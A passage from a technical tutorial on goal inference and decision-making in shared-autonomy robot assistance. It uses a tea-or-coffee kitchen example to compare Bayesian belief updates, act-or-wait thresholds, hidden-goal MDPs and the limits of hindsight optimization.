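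Even so, the robot can still influence its own belief through the position x. In Javdani and colleagues' cost function, a step costs α far from a target and proportionally less within a distance δ of it. If the person stays close to one target, probability therefore shifts towards it. That is reasonable if the person steered the hand there, but the robot may have moved it there while the person did nothing.

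If the robot applies the formula to steps without input, x⁺ equals x and the log-probability is −C. Far from every target, C is the same for all goals, so the belief doesn't change. If the hand rests δ/2 from the tea and far from the coffee, each update favours tea by a ratio of exp(α/2). If α is 0.04, for example, that ratio is 1.02 to 1, which compounds to 2.7 to 1 after one second at 50 updates a second. A designer can prevent this by skipping the update when there is no input, or by counting time spent near a target only if the person brought the hand there.

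### Conditioning on what the robot did

Input-only inference still models the person as if the robot were not helping. Javdani and colleagues compute the probability of each input as if the robot's action were always zero. This assumption does not fit people who let the robot work, or who push against it because they dislike its approach.

What the robot shows people can also change their inputs. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compared several feedback interfaces with a shared-autonomy baseline, keeping the controller, inference model and environment the same. The robot's predicted goal switched significantly less often with every feedback interface than with the baseline (p < 0.01 in both tasks). Since only the feedback differed, users must have been moving the joystick differently. So the probability of an input depends on what the robot has communicated, even when the arm position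 and goal are the same.

A fuller likelihood therefore includes the robot's most recent action a:

p(u | x, a, g)

The update takes the robot's action as given and counts only the person's response, including silence, as evidence. Suppose the robot brings the tea, and 60% of coffee drinkers correct it. Suppose 5% of tea drinkers also object, perhaps because the tin is in the way. Silence then has a probability of 0.95 for tea drinkers and 0.40 for coffee drinkers, which favors tea by about 2.4 to 1. Silence raises the belief in tea from 0.6 to 0.78, and a correction lowers it from 0.6 to 0.11.

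The person stays silent on 73 mornings in 100 and corrects the robot on the other 27. Weighted by these frequencies, the robot's belief in tea after silence and its belief after a correction average 0.6, the same as before it acted. Every correct Bayesian update preserves this average if the model's probabilities are right. The feedback error does not, because it raises the belief in tea to 0.98 whatever the person wants.

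A designer who has not measured the two rates can assume they are equal, which gives silence a ratio of 1. The robot then ignores some evidence, but it does not become more confident just because nobody spoke.

Repeated silences may not be independent evidence. If the 60% of coffee drinkers who object do so at once, and the other 40% never do, the second and third silences add no information, and the robot's belief in tea should stay at 0.78. Treating three silent moments as independent, each with a ratio of 2.4 to 1, would instead raise that belief to 0.95. This would bring back a milder form of the feedback error, because the robot's confidence would grow for as long as the person stood still. The likelihood therefore has to depend on the recent history as well as the latest action.

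People also have to notice the robot's wrong guess before they can correct it. Liu and colleagues had 20 participants steer a dot towards one of two closely spaced targets, and the researchers paused each trial halfway. With standard assistance, participants said the robot had understood them in only 38 of 100 trials. They correctly named the goal it had inferred in 54, barely better than guessing. When the robot exaggerated its motion to show which target it had inferred, they correctly named the goal in 96 or 99 of 100 trials, depending on the degree of exaggeration.

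These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly silence counts as evidence. If participants who didn't know guessed evenly, 54 correct answers mean that only about 8% could tell what the robot had inferred, while 96 correct answers mean that about 92% could. Suppose that 90% of the coffee drinkers who notice a wrong guess object, and tea drinkers never do. Silence would then favour tea by about 1.1 to 1 with standard motion and 5.8 to 1 with the clearer motion. Liu and colleagues did not directly test cases where the robot was confident but wrong, so it is unknown whether people would spot those errors as easily.

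### Learning how users act under assistance

In chapter 8 of his 2017 thesis, Javdani builds a response model for each user from data. He starts with a model of how that person acts without help, learned from unassisted trials, which keeps the way they pursue a goal separate from the way they respond to help. He then looks for the model closest to it that also reproduces, on average, certain features of the person's behaviour during assistance. Closeness here means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. By a standard result, the solution has the form

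p(u | history, g) ∝ p_alone(u | x, g) × exp(w · f)

where f is a list of features and w is a list of learned weights. If all the weights are zero, the model predicts that the person acts as if alone. Some features record whether the person opposed the assistance over the last few steps. Another measures how much cheaper the goal would be to reach with ideal help than without it. This feature lets the model represent people who go where they can succeed only if the robot does its part. Such a move looks like a mistake to a model of someone working alone, but under the learned model it can be good evidence of the goal.

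The robot uses the learned model both to update its belief and to choose its actions. For each possible action, it simulates a few steps of the person's likely response, so it can avoid help that the person would resist. Each new model changes how the robot helps, which changes the situations the person encounters next. Javdani therefore retrains the model after every trial on all the data so far, including trials with earlier versions of the assistance.

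He tested the method online with 55 users who moved a simulated robot through a grid to a goal that the robot did not know. One control mode moved it left and right, the other up and down. Moving one square took 80 or 240 milliseconds, depending on the terrain, and switching modes added 800. The robot could help only by switching modes. If the user and the robot both switched at once, the two switches cancelled out and the user still bore the delay. Javdani called this fighting. Each user completed 26 unassisted training trials and then 27 test trials with each of three methods:

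| Method | Average cost (proportional to time) | Fight ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 35.7 | – |
| Assistance that models the user as working alone | 18.8 | 0.057 |
| Assistance with the learned response model | 18.1 | 0.033 |

Compared with ordinary assistance, the learned model significantly reduced both fighting, by about 40% (p = 0.015), and cost, by only 4% (p = 0.039). Ordinary assistance had already reduced the cost by 47%. Users felt less in control with the learned model than with no assistance (p = 0.005) and did not rate it as significantly faster than ordinary assistance.

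The experiment supports the fuller likelihood only indirectly. The learned method changed both the belief update and how the robot planned its help, and the benefit may have come mostly from the planning. Some maps had only one goal, so the robot had no goal to infer, and Javdani did not measure how often the robot's belief was correct. A direct test would keep the robot's actions the same and compare the beliefs the two models produce from the same inputs.

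Javdani also points out that his model uses only a short history, whereas real users keep learning. With ordinary assistance, cost fell and users fought the robot less over successive trials, even though the robot's model never changed. The simulated look-ahead limits the method to discrete problems or to sampling, so it does not transfer directly to an arm's continuous motion.

### Treating inaction as evidence

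A robot can also mislead itself by standing still. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe an assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions and spoken instructions. It assumes that the person has a joint plan in mind, covering what both of them should do. It may then seem natural to infer the goal from both agents' actions:

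p(person's action, assistant's action | state, plan)

But the assistant chose its own action without knowing the plan. If it has not moved yet, this formula favours goals whose joint plan did not need it to move. The assistant then concludes that the person needs no help and continues to do nothing.

Suppose the tea is on a high shelf, so the joint plan for tea has the robot fetching it immediately with probability 0.9. The coffee is within the person's reach, so the plan for coffee has the robot standing still with probability 0.9. The robot waits one step to see what the person does. If it counts its own stillness as evidence, the ratio is 9 to 1 for coffee, and its belief in tea drops from 0.6 to 0.14. After a second step it drops to 0.02. This error is particularly harmful in a robot that waits to gather evidence.

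Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep the assistant from counting its own actions as evidence by treating them as interventions. They write this as do(a) in Judea Pearl's notation for causal reasoning, meaning that the assistant set the action itself, so the action is not evidence about its usual causes. The belief update then uses only the probability of the person's action. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, an outside observer can properly use both agents' actions as evidence, but the assistant cannot.

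How a person reacts when the robot waits is still evidence of their goal. If somebody looks up at the high shelf, waits, and then fetches a stool, the robot should use the fact that they fetched it to update its belief. In the fuller likelihood, the robot's waiting is one possible value of a, and p(fetches stool | robot waits, tea) may be much higher than p(fetches stool | robot waits, coffee).

The support for this correction comes from the derivation. The experiments compared the full system with versions that lacked language or actions, with literal instruction-following, and with a multimodal language model, but not with a version that made the inaction error. The assistant also stopped updating its belief before it began to act, so the error had little chance to appear.

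### Dependence on the person's whole policy

To interpret one action, the robot also needs to know what the person would have done if they had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies this in assistance games, in which a person and a robot share a reward but only the person knows the goal. The paper states that changes in the robot's belief depend on the person's entire policy as well as on the observed action.

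Their example uses building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Someone building A alone must start at the side, whereas someone building B alone can start with either block. If the person places a block at the side, a robot that models them as working alone gets a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 in favor of A. More generally, if the observed move is optimal for both the true goal and the alternative, the ratio can't exceed m to k, however rational the person is, where k is the number of optimal first moves for the true goal and m is the number for the alternative.

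Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Suppose the robot's prior belief in A is 0.25. If the person puts a block at the side, that belief rises to 0.4, but the robot still estimates that B is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot infers that they want B and adds the side block. A person who wants A therefore has no move that leads to it.

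The ceiling disappears if people take the robot's inference into account. Someone who wants B loses nothing by placing their block on top, so a side placement can signal A. If people choose nearly perfectly, a robot that expects this behaviour can treat a side placement as almost conclusive evidence of A. The state, the goals and the action are the same as before, but the likelihood has changed because people who want B now place their block on top.

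The signal is weaker when people are less reliable. With a prior of 0.25 and the robot's own rationality parameter set to 1, the paper's formulas give a belief in A of about 0.85 after a side placement if the person's β is 5. If β is 1, the belief is 0.40, no better than the ceiling.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove their results only for a restricted class of games in which signalling does not reduce the person's payoff, and test them only in the block example, without human participants. If a robot expects signals and people don't send them, it can do worse than a robot that doesn't expect them. Suppose people build as if they were alone, and a quarter of them want A. A robot that models them correctly always completes B, so it fails the 25% who want A. A robot that expects signals fails the people who want B but happen to start at the side, who are half of the 75%, or 37.5% of everyone.

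Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects signals has an advantage even when its model of people is inaccurate, because people have more control over what the robot does. If a user wants B and gets the wrong shape, they can place the block on top next time. With a robot that doesn't expect signals, a user who wants A can't get it by acting differently.

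## Calculating whether waiting is worth the delay

Even with a correct belief, a robot still has to decide whether to act now or wait for more evidence. In the kitchen example, it believes with probability 0.6 that the person wants tea. It can start making tea now, or wait one step, at a penalty of 1, to see whether the person reaches for something. At the next step it has to finish and serve either tea or coffee. Serving the wrong drink carries a penalty of 10, and switching to coffee after starting tea carries a penalty of 2. Only the ratios matter, so a designer could measure the penalties in seconds, money or annoyance.

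### The value equation

The standard method for such problems works backwards from the last step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research to choosing actions when part of the state is hidden. Let V(b, x) be the lowest expected cost that the robot can achieve from belief b and visible situation x. Then

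V(b, x) = min over a of [ Σ b(g) C(x, g, a) + Σ P(u | b, x, a) V(b′, x′) ]

The first sum runs over the goals and gives the immediate cost of action a. The second runs over everything the person might do next, including doing nothing. For each response u, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′, and x′ is the new situation. At the last step there is no second sum, so the robot serves the drink with the lower expected cost.

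The response model gives P(u | b, x, a), the average of P(u | x, a, g) over the robot's belief b. If action a stops people from revealing their goal, the updated belief b′ equals b, so the equation already counts the lost evidence against the action and needs no separate penalty.

### What one reach is worth

The *value of information* is how much expected loss falls when the robot observes something before choosing. If the robot has to serve a drink immediately, it serves tea and is wrong 40% of the time, for an expected loss of 4.0. If it could see one reach without delaying the drink, it would serve whichever drink the person reached for and be wrong 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 1.0. The reach is therefore worth 3.0. Knowing the goal for certain would be worth 4.0, the most any observation could be worth here.

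The value of information is never negative, because the robot can ignore what it sees. It is zero if nothing the robot might see would change its choice. For example, if the robot's belief that the person wants tea is 0.95, a reach towards the coffee lowers it to 0.68. The robot would still serve tea, so waiting for that evidence isn't worth the delay.

### Solving the example

Suppose the robot waits on 100 mornings. The person reaches for the tea on 58 of them and for the coffee on 42. The person wants coffee on four of the 58 and tea on six of the 42, so following the reach produces ten wrong drinks. The wrong drinks add 100 to the total loss and the delays add another 100, for an average loss of 2.0 per morning.

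If the robot starts on tea and the person then falls silent, whichever drink they want, the robot's belief that they want tea stays at 0.6. Finishing the tea has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4.0, while switching to coffee has an expected loss of 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.0. The robot therefore finishes the tea, so the expected loss of starting on tea is 4.0.

If the person instead keeps reaching as before, the robot carries on with the tea on 58 mornings and switches on 42. The switches add a penalty of 84 and the ten wrong drinks add 100, for a total of 184, or 1.84 per morning. Switching after a reach towards the coffee is the right choice, because its average penalty is 2 + 1.43 = 3.43, compared with 8.57 for finishing the tea.

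| Robot's choice and person's response | Switches in 100 mornings | Wrong drinks in 100 mornings | Cost per morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then follow the reach | 0 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Start on tea; person falls silent | 0 | 40 | 4.00 |
| Start on tea; person keeps reaching | 42 | 10 | 1.84 |

A robot that starts without waiting gains 1 by avoiding the delay. If the person keeps signalling, the robot loses 0.84 of that to switching, leaving a gain of 0.16. If the person falls silent, it loses 2.0. Wrongly assuming that the person will keep signalling therefore loses about twelve times as much as wrongly assuming that they will fall silent.

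### How responsive people have to be

Most people will fall somewhere between these cases. Let s now be the probability that the person keeps reaching after the robot starts, the same for both goals. Starting then costs

(1 − s) × 4 + s × 1.84 = 4 − 2.16s

This is less than 2 only if s is above 2 / 2.16, or about 0.93. A reach is worth 2.16 to a robot that has already started on tea, down from 3.0, because using the information now carries a switching penalty of 0.84.

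The expected loss is linear in s, so only the average value of s matters for a single morning. A designer who thinks people either always keep signalling or never do would have to be at least 93% sure that they always do before letting the robot start.

It is more realistic to let the response depend on the goal, since people who are getting the right drink have little reason to do anything. Suppose tea drinkers always stay silent, and coffee drinkers correct the robot unmistakably with probability q. A corrected start costs 2 and an uncorrected one costs 10, so starting costs

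0.4 × [2q + 10(1 − q)] = 4 − 3.2q

This is less than 2 if q is above 0.625. At q = 0.7 it is 1.76, so starting is better than waiting even though people are silent on 72 mornings in 100. Under the first model, starting would have been a clear mistake with that much silence. A designer should therefore measure how often people respond to wrong help, because the total amount of input they give is a poor indicator of whether the robot can safely start.

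If everyone who wants coffee corrects the robot, starting has a loss of 0.8, which is less than the 1.0 the robot would incur with a free reach, because these corrections are never misleading. Hindsight optimization assigns starting a loss of 0.8 whatever the true value of q.

The result depends on the robot not mistaking other objections for corrections. In the earlier example, 60% of coffee drinkers corrected the robot, but 5% of tea drinkers also objected because the tin was in the way. Without the tea drinkers' objections, starting would have an expected loss of 2.08. But on 3 mornings in 100, a tea drinker's objection makes the robot switch and serve the wrong drink, for a loss of 12. This raises the expected loss to 2.44, and q would have to exceed about 0.74 for starting to be better than waiting.

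### Why one confidence threshold is not enough

The same calculation shows how confident the robot should be before it starts. Let p be the probability it assigns to the person wanting tea. If p is between 0.1 and 0.9, a robot that waits will follow whichever reach it sees, so its expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 regardless of p.

If people fall silent, starting on tea costs 10(1 − p), which equals 2 at p = 0.8. Below that the robot should wait.

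If people keep signalling, misleading reaches add an average penalty of 1. The probability of a reach towards the coffee is 0.9 − 0.8p, and each one leads to a switch with a penalty of 2. The total penalty is 1 + 2(0.9 − 0.8p) = 2.8 − 1.6p, which equals 2 at p = 0.5 and falls as p rises. With two drinks, one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a robot whose users keep signalling can start on the likelier drink immediately.

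Predict-then-act systems usually have one fixed threshold. If it is 0.8 and people keep signalling, the robot waits unnecessarily at beliefs between 0.5 and 0.8, and loses up to 0.48 each time. If it is 0.5 and people stop signalling, the robot starts too soon at those same beliefs, and loses up to 3. An intermediate threshold still makes both mistakes, but each less often. To avoid both, the robot must predict how people will respond. A threshold tuned on users who keep steering may be far too low for users who stop.

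### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out a general form of this threshold. His program, LookOut, read incoming email and offered to open the user's calendar or create an appointment. It used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate, from the text of each email, the probability that the user wanted this help. It then compared the expected utility of acting with that of not acting.

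The comparison needs four utilities. Write A for acting and G for the case where the user has the goal, with ¬ for "not". Then u(A, ¬G), for example, is the utility of acting when the user doesn't want the service. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives the threshold

p* = [u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G)] / ([u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G)] + [u(A, G) − u(¬A, G)])

The first bracket is the harm done by unwanted action, and the last bracket is the benefit of wanted action. The system acts when the probability of the goal is above p*.

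In the kitchen, waiting carries a loss of 2 whichever drink the person wants. If people fall silent, the loss from starting on tea is 0 for a tea drinker and 10 for a coffee drinker. Starting and waiting then have equal expected loss when the probability of tea is p* = 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. If people keep signalling, the average loss from starting is 1.2 for a tea drinker, because one reach in ten misleads the robot into switching, at a loss of 12. For a coffee drinker the average is 2.8, with 1.8 from switches and 1.0 from wrong drinks. Then p* = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5.

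So Horvitz's rule gives the right answer in both cases, provided that the utility of acting accounts for what the robot will learn afterwards. The formula doesn't make this requirement explicit, so a designer could overlook it. The omission probably mattered little in LookOut, because its evidence was the text of an email, which was still available after the program acted.

Horvitz also considers asking the user. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, and a welcome question is worth less than doing what the user wanted. This produces two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

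The thresholds also depend on the situation. They rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is then worse, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more if the system does nothing. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on longer messages before they wanted scheduling help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. Such a delay can be worthwhile even if the system learns nothing from it.

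*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for language models that can either act or pass a case to someone else. If passing it on carries a penalty of c_l and a wrong action carries a penalty of c_w, the model should act only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c_l / c_w. With penalties of 2 and 10, the threshold is 0.8, the same as in the kitchen when people fall silent. The two problems are equivalent because in both, the system learns nothing after it acts.

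### When evidence arrives whatever the robot does

*Sequential testing* is an *optimal stopping* problem in which each observation carries a penalty and the observer decides when to stop looking and choose. It is simpler than assistance because the observer controls only how many observations to take and cannot influence what they show.

Suppose the kitchen robot can wait for as many reaches as it likes, at a cost of 1 each, with every reach an independent draw. It should keep watching until its belief in one of the drinks passes a boundary, and then serve that drink. At the boundary, serving now and watching once more have the same expected cost:

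10(1 − p) = 1 + (1 − p) + 2(0.9 − 0.8p)

The left side is the expected cost of serving the likelier drink now. On the right, 1 is the cost of watching. The next term is the expected cost of a misleading reach that confirms the wrong drink. The last term accounts for a reach in the other direction, which returns the belief to the middle range, where the expected cost is 2. The solution is p ≈ 0.84.

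If the robot starts with a belief of 0.6, seeing one reach moves it to 0.93 for tea or 0.86 for coffee. Both are past the boundary, so the robot should stop waiting after one reach even without a deadline, and the rule that it must finish at the next step doesn't make it do worse in this example. If reaches were less reliable, or if observing them carried a smaller penalty, the robot might do better to wait for several.

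Sequential testing is a good guide when a robot only watches, or when its help doesn't change how people behave. It goes wrong if the person stops reaching for things once the robot starts on the tea. In that case, to compare starting with waiting, the robot needs two probabilities for each response, one for when it is helping the person and one for when it has left them alone.

### Hidden-goal decision processes

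Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the *hidden-goal Markov decision process*, a model of assistance that allows for this difference. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) develops it further. The model is a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden, and the person and the assistant take turns to act or do nothing. The person's policy π(action | situation, goal) gives the probability of each action and need not be optimal.

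The model can represent lost evidence because π depends on the situation, which the assistant changes. The basic version assumes that the goal stays fixed during the episode and that the person responds only to the current situation.

The tea-or-coffee problem takes a few lines to solve, but Fern and Tadepalli showed in 2010 that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. In the 2014 proof, each possible goal is one clause of a logical formula. The person sets some of the formula's variables at random, the assistant sets the others, and the assistant earns a reward only if the hidden clause is true. Fern and colleagues call these cases pathological compared with realistic ones, because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late.

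They expect most people's first few actions to reveal a good deal about their goals, even if the assistant does nothing, and argue that the assistant can then choose well without planning to gather information. That argument holds only while the assistant's help doesn't prevent those actions.

#### A guarantee for greedy help

A more restricted model allows a much stronger result. In a *helper-action* process, the assistant has a matching way to help with each action the person might take, such as opening the door they are about to use. If the help suits the person's goal, they always accept it and the assistant earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, they carry on as they would have anyway, with no penalty.

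Fern and colleagues study a greedy assistant for this model. It tracks the goals still consistent with what the person has done, and offers the help that suits the goals with the greatest total prior probability. Its *regret* is the number of offers the person turns down, since an assistant that knew the goal would never have an offer refused. Its average regret is at most the entropy of the prior over goals, in bits.

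In the proof, each refusal lets the assistant rule out every goal that the offer would have suited. Because the assistant chose the offer most likely to suit the person's goal, each refusal leaves at most half of the remaining prior probability, and n refusals leave at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal is never ruled out, so n can't exceed −log₂ of its prior probability. The average of this limit over the goals is the entropy.

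With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the bound is 0.97 refusals. The actual average is 0.4, because the robot offers tea first and only coffee drinkers refuse. A wrong prior raises the bound by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prior and the assumed one. If the robot assumed 0.9 for tea, the bound would rise to 1.42. With equal priors over N goals, there are at most log₂ N refusals even in the worst case, or six for 100 goals.

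These results strongly support helping immediately, but they assume that people always refuse unsuitable help and lose nothing by refusing. In the kitchen example, that would mean q = 1 and a switching cost of zero. If a coffee drinker quietly accepts the tea, the assistant rules nothing out and the first step of the proof fails.

#### Experiments with people

Fern and colleagues tested their assistants with 12 computer science graduate students. In one game, the assistant opened doors in a grid, and opening the wrong door left the player no worse off than opening none. With two versions of the assistant, players needed 55% and 51% fewer actions than an optimal player without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%.

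The second game was a simulated kitchen with eight recipes, in which players could not simply ignore the help. One version of the assistant waited until its belief strongly favoured one dish, and saved 54% of actions. The other helped sooner and saved 64%, so a cautious assistant is not always better. The set-up probably favoured early help, though. Only the player could pour ingredients into the bowl, and the player could put a wrong ingredient back, so the assistant was likely to keep receiving evidence after it began to help. The two versions also estimated future effort differently, so their timing may not explain the whole difference.

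In simulations, planning several steps ahead raised the saving in the door game from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. Planning ahead made no significant difference in the kitchen game. The simulated players followed policies learned from real players, and the planner sampled from those same policies, so it could predict their responses more accurately than a real assistant could.

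### Which numbers matter most

A designer will rarely know exactly how bad each outcome is or how likely it is, so the table changes one number at a time in the tea-or-coffee example. The last two columns show how often people must keep signalling, or how often coffee drinkers must object, for starting to be better than waiting.

| Change | Cost of waiting | Signalling must continue more often than | Coffee drinkers must object more often than |
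|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Delay costs 0.5 | 1.5 | Starting never pays | 0.78 |
| Delay costs 2 | 3.0 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Wrong drink costs 5 | 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Wrong drink costs 20 | 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Switching costs 1 | 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Switching costs 3 | 2.0 | Starting never pays | 0.71 |
| Reaches are right 80% of the time | 3.0 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Belief in tea is 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

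If signalling is equally likely to continue under both goals, the robot should wait when the penalty for delay is below 0.84 and start when it is above 3.0. These values are about a twelfth and a third of the penalty for a wrong drink. The designer needs to know s only if the penalty for delay lies between them.

Under the first model, starting early is never worthwhile if the penalty for switching is more than about 2.4, even if people always keep signalling. A designer may be able to lower this penalty directly, for example by having the robot leave the tin closed until the last moment.

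As a wrong drink becomes worse, the required rate of objection rises towards 0.75 but never passes it. Watching one reach reduces the wrong drinks from 40 to 10 in 100 mornings, so a robot that acts immediately can match that only if the person corrects three quarters of its mistakes.

#### Costs

Patel and Chernova list several components of a person's cost, including physical effort, dislike of a task, the bother of dealing with the robot and the disturbance when it gets in the way. These are hard to quantify because they vary with the person, the situation and what the robot is doing. Patel and Chernova's evaluation assigns the same cost to almost every action and separately reports how often people had to move objects that the robot had put in the wrong place. A designer who can't quantify the costs could do the same, and check whether the choice between starting and waiting changes over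 the plausible range of costs.

#### The robot's belief

The thresholds are valid only if 60% of people to whom the robot assigns a 0.6 probability of wanting tea really want it. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) reports a test of a component that decides when a software agent should offer help. The component's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.336 on average. The best-fitting correction divided the log-odds by about 3.27, which turns a stated 0.9 into 0.66. A robot with a threshold of 0.8 would start at 0.9 but wait at 0.66.

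*Act or Escalate?* proves that if a system overstates its probability by a fixed amount, it behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount, and its expected loss rises with the size of the error.

Carefully derived thresholds can even do worse than a crude one if the probabilities are poor. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a software assistant that offers help when the estimated chance of acceptance exceeds

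C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

where C_FA is the cost of an unwanted offer, C_FN is the cost of a missed one and p_need is the probability that the user needs help. In one test with uncalibrated estimates of need, a fixed threshold of 0.5 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 81%. The formula scored 70%, and a version that used the costs alone scored 47%. The test used recorded streams of events, so the assistant's offers could not change what users did next.

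Why the robot is unsure may also matter. In *Vision*, which proposes ideas without testing them, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue that the same probability can call for different actions. If a home assistant is unsure because it has little data about a person, it should learn more. If it is unsure because the person's choices vary, it should stop asking and watching for a fixed preference that doesn't exist.

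This is good advice for learning over weeks, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do on a given morning. A person who has tea six days in ten still wants a particular drink today, and their reach shows which one as clearly as a stranger's would. But if they don't mind which drink they get, a wrong one does almost no harm and the robot has no reason to wait.

#### The value of waiting

Some systems can choose to wait but don't evaluate that choice properly. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026), the robot's planner could output "wait", but it sometimes acted when the scene gave too little evidence. In ambiguous cases, the robot picked up an object 23% of the time, compared with 50% for a variant that also received an explicit request.

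Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *See, Foresee, Act*, tested the effect of predicting what happens if a shop assistant leaves a customer alone. Their assistant chose among five actions, including leaving the customer alone. With a prediction for every action, it agreed with the preferred answer in 63.7% of cases. When the researchers removed only the prediction for leaving the customer alone, but kept that action available, agreement fell to 47.9%. Most of the examples were synthetic and the preferred answers came from rules and expert review, so the experiment doesn't show that the prediction would improve service for real customers.

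A designer also can't fix an assistant's bad timing by making it generally bolder or more cautious. *HALO* (2026) compares pairs of language models on the same moments in a task, with people judging whether each choice was acceptable. In one pair, the second model intervened 27 percentage points more often than the first, and its acceptability was 14 points higher. In another pair, the second model intervened 29 points more often, but its acceptability was 15 points lower. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intervening more.

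#### The response to help

How people respond to help is probably the hardest quantity to estimate, because a robot that always starts making tea can't learn this from its own record. Yet whether the help is worth having can depend on that response.

Patel and Chernova's results show how large the effect can be. They ran an existing household assistant, STREAK, with two simulated users that had the same household routines. One followed a script and never reacted to the robot directly. STREAK saved this user 20% of their actions, after subtracting those needed to undo its mistakes. The other was a language model that could accept the robot's help, undo it or move the object elsewhere. STREAK increased this user's actions by 160%.

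## Checking whether hindsight optimization is safe to use

Hindsight optimization lets a robot choose an action without estimating how people respond to help. It scores each action as if the robot will learn the person's goal immediately afterwards. This makes it fast enough to control a moving arm, but the score ignores whether the robot's help stops the person from signalling their goal.

### What the shortcut leaves out

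A policy π has a different expected cost for each goal g. Call it V^π_g(x), where x is the visible situation. The robot doesn't know the goal, so it needs a single policy that does well on average over its belief b:

V*(b) = min over π of Σ b(g) V^π_g(x)

In his thesis, Javdani derives the shortcut by swapping the minimum and the average:

V_HS(b) = Σ b(g) [min over π of V^π_g(x)] = Σ b(g) V_g(x)

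Now each goal has its own best policy, which is possible only if the robot knows the goal. Being able to pick a separate policy for each goal can't raise the cost, so V_HS is never higher than the true cost V*. The same averaging scores a single action a:

Q_HS(b, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, a)

Here Q_g(x, a) is the cost of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible for goal g. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) proposed this formula under the name QMDP, and *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied it to joystick control.

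The exact value equation in the previous section updates the belief to b′ after each possible response u. The shortcut replaces the future cost V(b′, x′) with Σ b′(g) V_g(x′). By Bayes' rule,

P(u | b, x, a) × b′(g) = b(g) × P(u | x, a, g)

The right-hand side sums to b(g) over all responses. So if the next situation x′ doesn't depend on the response, the score doesn't depend on the response model. If the person's response also moves something, the score includes the effect of the movement but not what the response reveals about the goal. In both cases, the score doesn't reward an action for producing evidence about the goal or penalize it for destroying that evidence.

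Javdani and his co-authors use the names hindsight optimization and QMDP for the same method, but *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) distinguishes them. In that paper, hindsight optimization assumes that uncertainty can't change, while QMDP assumes that it disappears after the next action. Under either assumption, the planner has no reason to seek information.

### Scoring the tea-or-coffee example

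Suppose the kitchen robot will know the person's goal at the next step. Starting on tea then has no penalty if they want tea and a penalty of 2 for switching if they want coffee, for an average of 0.8. Waiting has a penalty of 1 whichever drink they want, so the planner starts on tea.

| First action | Shortcut's score | True cost if the person keeps reaching | True cost if starting silences the person |
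|---|---|---|---|
| Start on tea | 0.8 | 1.84 | 4.00 |
| Wait | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Start on coffee | 1.2 | 2.16 | 6.00 |

Every score is too low because each is a lower bound. This is harmless if the scores are all too low by about the same amount. When the person keeps reaching, the score for starting on tea is 1.04 too low and the score for waiting is 1.00 too low, so starting is still the better choice. The shortcut then makes the right choice at any belief in this example, because starting immediately on the more likely drink is also best under the exact calculation.

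If the person falls silent, the score for starting on tea is 3.20 too low, while the score for waiting is still only 1.00 too low. The planner therefore starts on tea, which doubles the expected cost from 2.0 to 4.0.

The score of 0.8 is the true cost only if every coffee drinker corrects the robot and no tea drinker objects. If a share q of coffee drinkers correct it, the true cost is 0.8 + 3.2(1 − q).

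The score also has no term for serving the wrong drink, because a robot that knows the goal never serves it. Suppose the person were allergic to the wrong drink, so that serving it cost 100 instead of 10. The shortcut would still give starting a score of 0.8 and waiting a score of 1, so the robot would still start. For a person who falls silent, the true costs would be 40 for starting and 11 for waiting.

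### Waiting for knowledge that never comes

The same assumption can make a robot wait too long. Suppose the kitchen robot can't undo an action once it starts, has no deadline, and is serving somebody who has sat down and closed their eyes. Starting tea now has an expected cost of 4. Waiting still has an estimated cost of 1, because the shortcut assumes the robot will know the goal at the next step.

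The robot waits, and the person does nothing. The belief in tea is still 0.6 and the scores are still 4 and 1, so the robot waits again. After four steps, the total penalty for waiting equals the average penalty for serving tea immediately, and the person still has no drink. The robot would start only if its belief passed 0.9, which can't happen without evidence.

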